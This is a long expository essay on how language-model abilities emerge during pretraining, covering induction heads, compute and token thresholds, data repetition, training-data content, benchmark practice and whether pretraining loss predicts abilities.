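Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorvik, a name that was not in the model's training data, and the tokenizer splits it into "Zor" and "vik". When "Zor" appears again, the model should still predict "vik" next if it can use the earlier part of the story.

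Two attention heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "vik" also records that "Zor" came just before. The later head, called an induction head, attends to positions just after an earlier "Zor" and makes the token there more likely to come next. The later head needs the earlier head's output, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

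Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). To identify induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, so that it could not rely on phrases memorised in training. They also measured how much the models gained from context by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th.

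Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this gap rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the average loss curve, where learning arithmetic, for example, would barely show.

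For small models, there is good evidence that the heads caused the improvement. Removing them from a trained model greatly reduced its gain from context. Changing the attention mechanism so that a single layer could do what the heads do led one-layer models to improve too, and two-layer models to improve earlier. For larger models, the evidence is mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement.

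### What a fixed token count means for compute

By the 6ND estimate, training on 2.5 billion tokens takes 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for a model with 100 million parameters and 1.5 × 10²⁰ for one with 10 billion. If both models form induction heads at that point, the larger one needs 100 times as much compute to form them.

The ordinary models that Olsson and colleagues trained range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The smallest had induction heads by the end of the window, at 5 billion tokens, when it had used 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The largest had used 10²⁰ FLOPs after only 1.3 billion tokens, which was too early for it to have them. The largest model therefore lacked the skill with about 250 times the compute that the smallest had needed to gain it. This is much stronger evidence against the threshold claim than the fivefold gap between GPT-3 and LaMDA on arithmetic.

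The window is imprecise because the researchers saved these models only when the number of training steps had doubled. For most sizes, two of the saves came at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so model size could shift the timing by a factor of up to about two without anyone noticing, though that is small compared with the thousandfold range of sizes. The researchers also trained each model only once.

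A bigger limitation is that this skill is not emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, because even a model with 13 million parameters has it. By this measure, a two-layer model gains about as much from context as one with 13 billion parameters, even though large models do far better at few-shot tasks. Induction heads show that the threshold claim isn't true of every ability, but they are weaker evidence about the abilities that only large models have.

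The number of training tokens can't fully explain why some abilities emerge. All the GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, yet only the larger ones could do the survey's arithmetic test.

### Batch size, passage length and repetition

Even for induction heads, there is no universal token count. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied two settings that developers choose before training. The batch size, B, is the number of passages a model processes before each update of its parameters. The context size, C, is the number of tokens in each passage. (This C is not the C for compute in 6ND.)

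They trained small models with 50 to 350 million parameters on up to a billion tokens of web text, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of the 35 models in the analysis, they found the point at which the strongest induction head began to form. This formula fitted the number of updates, U, needed to reach it:

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), where T = e^13.26, or about 570,000

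Each update uses B × C tokens, so the number of tokens needed is:

tokens = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. The larger batch makes each update more accurate, but less than twice as useful. The table gives the formula's predictions for four of the study's settings.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates | Tokens |
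|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 10,200 | 21 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 (Pythia) | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

From the first row to the last, the number of tokens rises about 40-fold and the number of updates falls by a factor of 26.

Model size had no detectable effect on how many updates induction heads took to form. This comparison directly tests the threshold claim, because if induction heads formed at a fixed number of FLOPs, a model ten times larger would need a tenth as many updates at the same batch and context size. Adding model size to the formula would then give it an exponent of −1. Aoyama and colleagues estimated the exponent at −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.13. They got much the same result when they measured how often the model predicted the right token instead of where its heads attended.

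The formula fits their own models well, and it mostly did well on models left out of the fit. It does less well on the models trained by Olsson and colleagues, who used passages of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update, or a batch size of 128. With those settings, the formula predicts that induction heads begin to form at about 370 million tokens. In the small models, which had frequent checkpoints, they formed at 1 to 3 billion.

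Part of this gap may come from measuring the start of the change in one study and the whole change in the other. The passages were also four times longer than any used to fit the formula, and the small models' learning rate kept rising until 1.5 billion tokens. T probably depends on details of training that the formula leaves out.

Repetition in the training text also matters, mainly for whether induction heads form and how quickly they strengthen. Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context sizes fixed and varied the share of passages in which some pair of neighbouring tokens appears more than once. With more repetition, the heads strengthened faster once they had begun to form. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. The point at which heads began to form didn't shift significantly, but the test covered so few settings that it could have missed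 a moderate effect.

In another experiment, they generated text while controlling how often tokens were repeated and how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models, a fairly clear boundary separated text that produced induction heads from text that didn't. By their fitted formula, if 10% of tokens are repeats, the same token must follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form, and if only 1% are repeats, it must follow about 89% of the time. When the text fell below this boundary, the heads did not form within the length of training they tested.

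### Three models with a billion parameters

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) looked for induction heads in checkpoints of three public models: Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other token.

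Pythia had at least three induction heads by about 6 billion tokens, OLMoE by 20 billion and OLMo by 23 billion. According to Xu, Pythia learned from a collection of text called the Pile, and the other two models from one called DCLM. Induction heads may take three or four times as much text to form on DCLM, but these figures alone don't establish that.

But these figures are upper limits, because Xu could test only checkpoints that the developers had released, and chose about ten per model. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads could have formed much earlier. Pythia's three heads appeared between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and a separate check found at least one strong induction head at about 2 billion. OLMo had two heads at 10 billion tokens and a third by 23 billion. It therefore needed between 1.6 and about 20 times as many tokens as Pythia to reach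 three heads.

Pythia and OLMo both used about 2.1 million tokens per update, so Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives little reason to expect a difference. The training text might explain the difference, but the models also vary in design; for example, OLMo has twice as many attention heads in each layer. The comparison also includes only one run of each model. If the difference is real, it is as much evidence against a fixed number of FLOPs as against a fixed number of tokens, because models of the same size use the same compute per token.

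Xu also found that the heads responsible for the skill change during training. In each model, only about a third of the heads in the first or final set of induction heads were in both. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE had almost entirely lost the pattern by the end of training. The formation of induction heads therefore marks when a model gains the skill, but the model may later use different heads for it.

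### The order in which skills appear

Induction is one of the first skills a language model learns. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks, using checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. Fifty-three of the tasks were basic, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined basic tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

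For each model, the researchers noted the first checkpoint at which accuracy on each task passed 80%, and ranked the tasks in that order. They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of models, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

The models learned copying first. Next came simple changes to strings of letters, picking facts out of a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to, followed by logic and simple world knowledge. Arithmetic with several steps came late. The number of tokens needed for a given task varied between models much more than the order did.

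We can't infer from a stable order of learning whether data or compute determines when skills appear. The number of parameters is constant within a training run, so compute is proportional to the number of tokens, and ranking tasks by either gives the same order. After seeing a model learn one skill, a developer can still use the order to make a reasonable guess about which skills will come next, even without knowing how much more training they will take.

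The result depends heavily on how "learned" is defined. With a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy, the average correlation was 0.86. With a threshold of half of each model's own best score on the task, the average fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models the correlation was 0.09.

They argue that a fixed threshold is better because it marks the point at which a model can do the task. A model whose best translation score is 4% passes the relative threshold at 2%, when it still can't translate. This is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but they may also make the models look more alike. Tasks that a model never learned all tied for last place in that model's ranking, so two models that failed the same hard tasks would seem to agree about when those tasks are learned.

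In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task passed the threshold no earlier than either of the basic tasks it was built from. In 19 cases it passed before one of them, and in 3 it passed before both. Those 3 all involved picking out the first letter of a word or phrase. The 54 cases include ties, which are likely when checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart. Induction heads would usually have formed before the first of these checkpoints.

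The researchers could also reconstruct much of a combined task's learning curve without testing the model on that task during training. They recorded the model's internal activity on each task and predicted the missing curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But they recorded activity only on questions that the model answered correctly, so the method requires a model that can already do the task, and developers can't use it to predict when a new skill will appear.

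### When compute grows but new text doesn't

D in 6ND counts every token the model processes, including repeats, although so far "more tokens" has meant more new text. A full pass through a collection of text is called an epoch, and a second epoch takes as much compute as the first.

Repetition of training data will probably become more common. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly, while training compute grows exponentially. Some kinds of text are already scarce, including mathematics, medical text, good code and text in languages other than English.

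Training on the same data for a few epochs does almost no harm. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compared two models with 8.7 billion parameters that used the same compute. One was trained for one epoch on 178 billion different tokens, and the other for four epochs on 44 billion. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

The Chinchilla formula helps show how small that 0.5% increase in loss is. For a model of this size, it gives a loss of 2.29 nats after one epoch of 44 billion tokens and 2.15 after 178 billion unique tokens, a difference of 0.14. A 0.5% increase on 2.15 is about 0.01 nats, so by this rough estimate, repeating the text three more times gave over 90% of the benefit of new text.

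For this pair of models, compute and the total number of tokens processed predict the loss much better than the amount of unique text does. This stops being true when the text is repeated enough times. The same study found worthwhile gains up to about 16 epochs, beyond which the benefit of more epochs quickly fell to almost nothing. In some runs, including those of models trained for 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through training even as compute kept increasing.

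Suppose a developer has used all its text once and follows Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. If repetition becomes a serious problem at 16 epochs, the developer could use 16 times as many tokens and 16 times as many parameters before reaching that point, which would take 256 times as much compute. The true figure could be quite different, since larger models may tolerate repetition less well, and a developer short of good mathematical text would reach the limit sooner for mathematics than for general web pages.

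When the collection of text is fixed, a larger compute budget improves the model only while more parameters or another pass over the text still helps. Beyond that point, the developer needs new text or a different training method to improve the model further, and more compute used in the same way can make it worse.

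## Does the content of the training data move the threshold?

The performance of Google's PaLM 62B is hard to reconcile with a fixed compute threshold. Wei and colleagues report that it beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, although those two models had more parameters and used more training compute. The tasks include naming films from strings of emojis, solving logic puzzles and answering questions in Persian.

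| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss by the Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.96 |

GPT-3 used only 8% more compute than PaLM 62B and far less text, so its failures could come from a poor split of compute between parameters and text. LaMDA's failures are harder to explain this way, because it used almost twice PaLM 62B's compute and the formula gives it a slightly lower loss.

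Better training text is one possible explanation. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM's text had more code and more languages than LaMDA's. But Google also changed the model's design, including how it represents numbers, and no study had tested each difference separately. The text also wasn't enough on its own, because the smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on the same text and still couldn't answer the Persian questions.

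### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, looked at the effect of training text across 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but no later training as chatbots. The models have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers estimated each model's compute as 6ND and fitted this formula to scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school mathematics test:

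accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + θ × New

Here *r* is the accuracy from guessing, and *c* is the logarithm of compute at the point of emergence. For an older model below that point, the formula predicts an accuracy of *r*. Above it, predicted accuracy rises by *a* for each unit of log *C*. "New" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so *θ* is the average lead in accuracy of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

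That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers chose November 2023 because developers began describing methods that prepare models for such tests around then. Some added instructions and worked answers to the pretraining text. Others, including the developers of Gemma and Llama 3, compared different mixes of text by their benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. The model trains on questions of the same kind as those in the test, not on leaked test questions.

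Most developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't measure how much test-like material each model has seen. The researchers instead trained every model on the same large amount of such material through fine-tuning, a short extra stage of training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model went through the material three times. For Llama 2 7B, the multiple-choice fine-tuning added less than 0.01% to the compute used in pretraining.

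After this practice, the newer models no longer had a significant lead on either test. Older models had improved a great deal, sometimes from chance level to well above it, while newer models had gained little, as we would expect if they had already practised. Moving the cutoff date by two months in either direction didn't change the result. The researchers also recreated the gap by giving practice to only one group of older models. That group took a slightly larger lead than the newer models had held, and further practice for all the models removed it.

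### Answering with a letter

The newer models' lead on MMLU depended on the question format. In the usual multiple-choice format, the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the tester takes the option the model rates as the most probable continuation as the model's answer. Newer models had no significant lead on MMLU in the cloze format. Testers normally use the cloze format for HellaSwag and for ARC, a set of school-level questions, and newer models had no lead on either until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

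Rewriting the questions as multiple choice also created a threshold. ARC and HellaSwag show no emergence in the cloze format, but when the same models had to answer with a letter, their scores stayed near chance up to somewhere between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs, then rose sharply. The jump remained under the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues recommended.

The jump on these tests is real, but much of it comes from a mundane skill, giving the letter that matches the right answer. Small models could already pick out some of the right answers and mainly lacked this skill.

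### How far the threshold moves

To measure the effect on emergence, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested only the older models at several stages of fine-tuning and estimated the point of emergence at each stage. Without practice questions, performance on MMLU emerged at around 10²² FLOPs, roughly the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, it emerged at around 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly the compute used to train Pythia 410M. This lowered the threshold about 17-fold with some 20 million tokens of practice, compared with 300 billion tokens in Pythia's pretraining. The threshold for GSM8K also fell as practice increased.

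This is strong evidence against the threshold claim, because the researchers changed the training data of the same models without changing their pretraining compute.

But the experiment also makes compute look like a better predictor. The researchers fitted a straight line to the older models' MMLU accuracy against the logarithm of their compute. The line explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before any practice and 95% after 64,000 practice questions. Before practice, every Pythia model scored at chance and the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2, but with equal practice all three families followed nearly the same trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Pretrained models with more compute sometimes score lower than those with less, but the best scores that models reach after further training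 rise steadily with compute.

The budget claim therefore comes out stronger. The threshold claim could survive in a weaker form, in which an ability appears at about the same compute in models with similar training text. (If practice brings out abilities in small models, it may also help with forecasting.)

The larger models in this group mostly had more compute too, so the 95% doesn't show that compute predicts accuracy better than size does. Comparing Llama 3 8B with Llama 2 70B is more informative. By the 6ND estimate, training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs for Llama 3 8B and 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. The researchers found that the two perform about equally well, as the compute view predicts, but this is only one pair of models.

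### What the causal argument assumes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better mainly because they have been trained more on the kinds of task the benchmarks test. In their causal model, a model's date can affect its accuracy through the amount of this training or directly, for instance through better methods. They estimate that this training accounts for 7.1 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and that the direct effect is −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. The direct estimate for GSM8K has a standard error of 3.2, however, so a direct advantage of 6 points would still be consistent with the data.

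These estimates assume that practice after pretraining has the same effect as practice mixed into pretraining. The researchers offer some support for this. They trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and GSM8K scores, and it was right 74% of the time. After the older models had practised, its accuracy fell to 52%, close to chance.

They also have to assume that after enough practice, a model's earlier practice makes no difference. Their evidence for this is that the older models caught up, which is the result they want to interpret. The data would look the same if newer models had other advantages that happened to disappear with fine-tuning.

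Another assumption is that a given amount of practice adds the same number of points at every level of compute. This can't be exactly right, because the paper estimates that the smallest models still score at chance on MMLU after 64,000 practice questions.

The same practice narrowed the gap on five harder tests but did not always close it. The newer models' lead vanished on GPQA and MuSR, and shrank by 40% on BBH, where it was no longer significant. It shrank by 33% on the hardest MATH problems and by 19% on MMLU-Pro, and remained significant on both. The practice material may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant, though it could still reflect a small, real improvement.

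### How often a model has to see a verb

Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so these results don't show what happens when developers change the pretraining text. Wei, Garrette and colleagues tested this on English grammar in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021). They trained copies of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The models had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The section adds/add nothing".

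The researchers picked 60 verbs and removed every sentence containing them. Then they put some back, so that each singular and plural form appeared a set number of times, from once in one version of the text to 10,000 times in another. They trained a new model on each version. The size of the text varied by less than 1%, so parameters and compute were practically constant.

Errors fell steadily as the number of examples rose. The researchers conclude that BERT needs between 10 and 100 examples to work out whether a verb form is singular or plural, although one good example would be enough in principle.

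The 2022 survey cites this as a case in which a threshold frequency switches on the learning of a grammatical rule. That is a little misleading, because BERT seems to have learned the rule itself from other verbs. Its error rate on natural sentences was 8.8% when the subject and verb had never occurred together in training, and 3.3% when they had. A model that had only memorized word pairs would get half of the unseen pairs wrong. For the rarest verbs, BERT had not learned which form was singular and which was plural.

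Training data can also keep a model from using knowledge it has. The researchers kept the number of examples of one verb form constant and added examples of the other. BERT then tended to choose the more common form and made more errors on the first, even though a separate classifier could still tell from BERT's internal activity whether that form was singular or plural.

### When more examples aren't enough

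Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model can fail to learn facts from its training text even when it trains on that text for longer. They mixed ordinary web text with biographies of 320,000 invented people and trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of this mixture. They varied only the share of biographies, and tested the models by asking them to complete sentences about the people.

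When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text, the models recalled almost nothing. Above 30%, accuracy began to climb. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of four times as many people, scored near zero when the share was 30% or less and about 80% when it was 40%. Models of the same size used the same compute. The jumps also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so strict scoring didn't cause them.

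The researchers then trained a small model on the 20% mixture for 16 times as long. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times in training, but the model still recalled almost none of them. It had processed about 100 billion tokens of biographies, roughly seven times as many as a model trained for the normal length on the 45% mixture. For this skill, the share of relevant text mattered more than the total amount, and 16 times the compute did not make up for a low share.

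Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that one more unit of capacity could cut the loss by 1.0 on biographies or by 0.3 on web text. If biographies are 20% of the text, using the unit on them cuts the average loss by 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20, while using it on web text cuts it by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so training that minimises the average loss would favour the web text. If biographies are 30% of the text, the reductions are 0.30 and 0.21, so training would favour the biographies.

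A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so the next unit of capacity might cut the loss there by only 0.1. Biographies would then be worth learning even at 20% of the training text. This fits another of the team's results, that recall at a fixed share jumped once models passed a certain size, and that this size was larger when the share was smaller. The number of parameters a model needs to learn a set of facts therefore depends on what else is in its training text.

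The explanation also implies that training on fewer biographies could help, and it did. When the researchers removed some at random, the models memorised more biographies in total, because each remaining one appeared more often.

These shares are far higher than in real training, where a source such as Wikipedia may supply less than 0.1% of the tokens. Invented biographies are also an extreme case, because learning one fact doesn't help a model learn any other. But the researchers also saw sharp jumps on a task that required calculating the slope of a line, and when they repeated the biography experiment with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

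### Comparing countries

A newer experiment found a threshold at much lower shares of the training data. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters to identify which of two countries is larger. Each model trained on 1.1 billion tokens, of which 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% were correct comparisons.

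When relevant text made up 0% or 0.01% of the training data, the models never learned the task. Early on they tended to name the country that appeared more often in the text, and later they always chose either the first country mentioned or the last. With 0.1% relevant text, the models began to make correct comparisons after about 2,500 training steps, and with 1%, within the first 1,000. The ability therefore appeared somewhere between about 110,000 and 1.1 million tokens of relevant text, with no change in parameters or compute.

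The example sentences used the same wording and countries as the test, so the models may have memorised some of the answers. The rest of the training text also affected the results. In natural text, a few countries appear very often and most appear rarely; OLMo 2's pretraining text mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. When the researchers evened out these frequencies, the models relied less on how often a country was mentioned and learned to compare countries sooner.

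These strategies appeared in the same order in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on natural text, though not every model went through all of them on every task. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* also found that skills appear in a similar order across different mixes of training text. The content of the text may therefore have more effect on when abilities appear than on their order.

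### Few-shot learning from the pattern of the data

Training data can produce an ability that it was not designed to teach. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence showed a transformer eight labeled characters, then a ninth to label.

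A character's label never changed during training, so the model could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the last character had already appeared three times with its label, so the model could also copy the label from earlier in the sequence. The researchers checked which method it had learned by testing it on characters absent from training, with random labels that it could learn only from the sequence.

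The transformer learned from context only if many of its training sequences were bursty, meaning that the same character recurred within a sequence, and if the data contained many different characters, each fairly rare. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved its few-shot learning but made it worse at memorising. It could do both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in about the same proportions as words in a language. Natural language is also bursty and has many rare words. A rare name, for example, tends to appear several times in one article and then not again for a long while.

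In some runs, the model learned to use the context and then relied on it less as training went on, so extra compute weakened the ability. The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time, never beat chance on the few-shot test, even with the same number of parameters and the same data.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports a small experiment with text that suggests the same thing. Models trained on artificial sequences before 10 billion tokens of web text tended to acquire several context-dependent skills earlier than models trained only on the web text. The ability to continue a pattern did not appear earlier, and the researchers say they would need a larger sample to draw firm conclusions.

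## Does compute act only by lowering the training loss?

Changing a model's size or the amount or content of its training text can change when abilities appear, but it also changes the pretraining loss. Parameters and tokens may therefore affect abilities only through the loss. If this hypothesis is right, two models with the same loss have the same abilities, regardless of how much compute each one used.

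Wei and colleagues anticipated the idea in their 2022 survey, which plotted MMLU scores against models' perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A loss of 2.2 is a perplexity of about 9, as if the model were choosing between nine equally likely tokens. For Gopher and Chinchilla, perplexity followed training compute so closely that the plot couldn't show which of the two mattered. Wei and colleagues warned that this correlation might not last.

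### One curve for every model size

Du and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training three models of very different sizes. The table gives each run's compute, estimated as 6ND, and how much text each model had processed by the time it had used as much compute as the smallest model's full run.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Tokens processed at 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
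| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2.7 × 10²² | 3 trillion |
| 6 billion | 3 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 750 billion |
| 32 billion | 2.5 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 140 billion |

All three models had the same tokenizer, basic transformer design and mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and evaluated it on 12 tests, six in each language. The tests covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams and math word problems.

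Du and colleagues plotted test scores against training loss and found that the points from all three models fell on one curve for each test. When they plotted the same scores against compute, the models formed separate curves on most tests. They conclude that loss is a better indicator of ability than compute.

The comparison is slightly biased against the compute explanation. At 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs, the largest model was only about 6% of the way through its run, and stopping that early in a learning-rate schedule can worsen results. By the Chinchilla formula, three properly scheduled models with these sizes and token counts would differ in loss by only about 0.05 nats. But if the schedule did worsen the largest model's results, it raised the loss and lowered the scores together, as the loss hypothesis predicts.

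Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and gave each one a schedule that matched the length of its training. The final scores on each test again largely fell on one curve. Published results for the Pythia and LLaMA models showed the same pattern, except that LLaMA 65B scored lower during the first 10% of its training than smaller LLaMA models with the same loss. Smoothing in the published curves might have caused this, but the researchers could not check because they had no checkpoints.

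### A threshold at 2.2 nats

On eight of the 12 tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a collection of Chinese exams called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved. (The 2.2 in the earlier equal-loss calculation is a different measurement, because that calculation used a formula fitted to DeepMind's text.) Three BIG-Bench tasks from the 2022 survey also had clear turning points.

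The threshold on the two sets of exams remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right option or used the Brier score. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but it can do so without the model learning any answers. In the version used here, where lower is better, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5. A model that gives each of the four options 25% scores 0.75 without having learned any more about the questions. The models did no better than 0.75 until the loss reached 2.2.

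The evidence is weaker for a shared threshold than for shared curves. All 28 smaller models, trained with at most 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs each, stayed near chance on these four tests, so only the three large models crossed the threshold. The researchers understandably trained each of those three only once, since the largest took 20 days on 2,048 processors. The four tests are also two kinds of test in two languages, which makes their common threshold less surprising.

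Still, the three models differ 21-fold in parameters, and even the smallest passed the threshold. GPT-3 13B scored at chance on MMLU, although it had nearly nine times as many parameters as that smallest model and almost as much training compute.

A loss threshold could explain why abilities seemed to appear at certain model sizes. Du and colleagues point out that if every model in a family trains on the same number of tokens, the loss depends only on size, so crossing a certain loss looks like crossing a certain size. That size would be different in a family trained on more text. By the Chinchilla formula, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes 8.9 billion parameters with 100 billion tokens, but only 2.5 billion with 300 billion tokens. Compute could also seem to decide when an ability appears just because it predicts loss well, since models that divide compute sensibly between parameters and data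 need similar amounts of it to reach the same loss.

They therefore propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

### A small model that doesn't fit

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) looked for loss thresholds in an artificial task, using very small transformers of four sizes. Each training passage mixed segments from several series of points. Each series followed its own fixed rule, and a label marked the start of each segment. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume the right series. It could identify the series only from the label when predicting the first new point, but for later points it could also use the new points it had already seen.

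The larger models learned to resume a series after fewer training examples, but all four sizes learned to do it at similar losses. Two skills within this task had different thresholds. The ability to predict the first point from the label appeared at a loss of about 0.065, and the ability to predict the second point appeared at just over 0.1. (These losses are squared errors, not nats.)

In another comparison, though, the smallest model began to use the label at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did, a sizeable gap on this scale. The results still broadly agree with the loss hypothesis, as Daniels and colleagues think, but here model size made some difference even at equal loss, with the same data and training method.

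### The same loss on different text

Losses on different kinds of text aren't comparable, so a threshold of 2.2 nats can't be applied to a model trained on different text. The loss also depends on the tokenizer, because it is an average per token. Tokens that are twice as long give about twice the loss for equally good predictions. Du and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest measuring every model's loss on one public collection of text, with a correction for the tokenizer.

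However, the result can depend on which text is used to measure the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups had the same HellaSwag scores at the same loss. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at equal loss. On CoQA, a reading comprehension test, the RedPajama models looked better with one of these loss measures and worse with the other.

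Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined more than 6,000 checkpoints to see which parts of training change the relationship between loss on general text and loss on the right answers to test questions. They varied the training text, tokenizer, network design, model size, passage length and optimiser settings. The table shows six of their models, each with about 420 million parameters, after training on roughly 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba carries a running summary of the passage forward instead of using attention.

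| Training text | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile (part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 used about the same compute and had the same average loss on general text. But the FineWeb-Edu model's loss on the correct benchmark answers was 0.74 nats lower. Most of that gap came from MMLU, and the C4 model did slightly better on two common-sense tests. The models trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on general text, yet they did worse on the benchmark answers than the FineWeb-Edu models. Switching the architecture from Llama to Mamba made much less difference than changing the training data.

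Training on practice questions can also move a loss threshold. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained models on such questions, the point of emergence on MMLU fell from about the compute of Pythia 6.9B to about that of Pythia 410M. The Chinchilla formula predicts pretraining losses of about 2.1 nats for the larger model and 2.4 for the smaller. A loss threshold, like a compute threshold, can therefore hold only among models with similar training text.

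### Equal loss, unequal ability

The evidence fits the hypothesis better when models are trained on the same text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that model size, passage length and optimiser settings had almost no effect on the relationship between the two losses, and that the tokenizer and network design had little effect. They conclude that models trained on the same text to similar losses will do about equally well on tests.

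The study measured the loss on correct answers, not how many questions the models answered correctly. That loss can fall smoothly even if a model never does better than guessing, as happened with Mamba on the harder part of ARC. The study therefore doesn't show whether models with equal loss start to succeed at the same point.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, deliberately produced models with the same loss but different abilities. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text. Because they had generated the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and they trained each model until its loss was close to that minimum. Then they tested how well a simple classifier could recover the hidden structure of a sentence from each model's internal activity.

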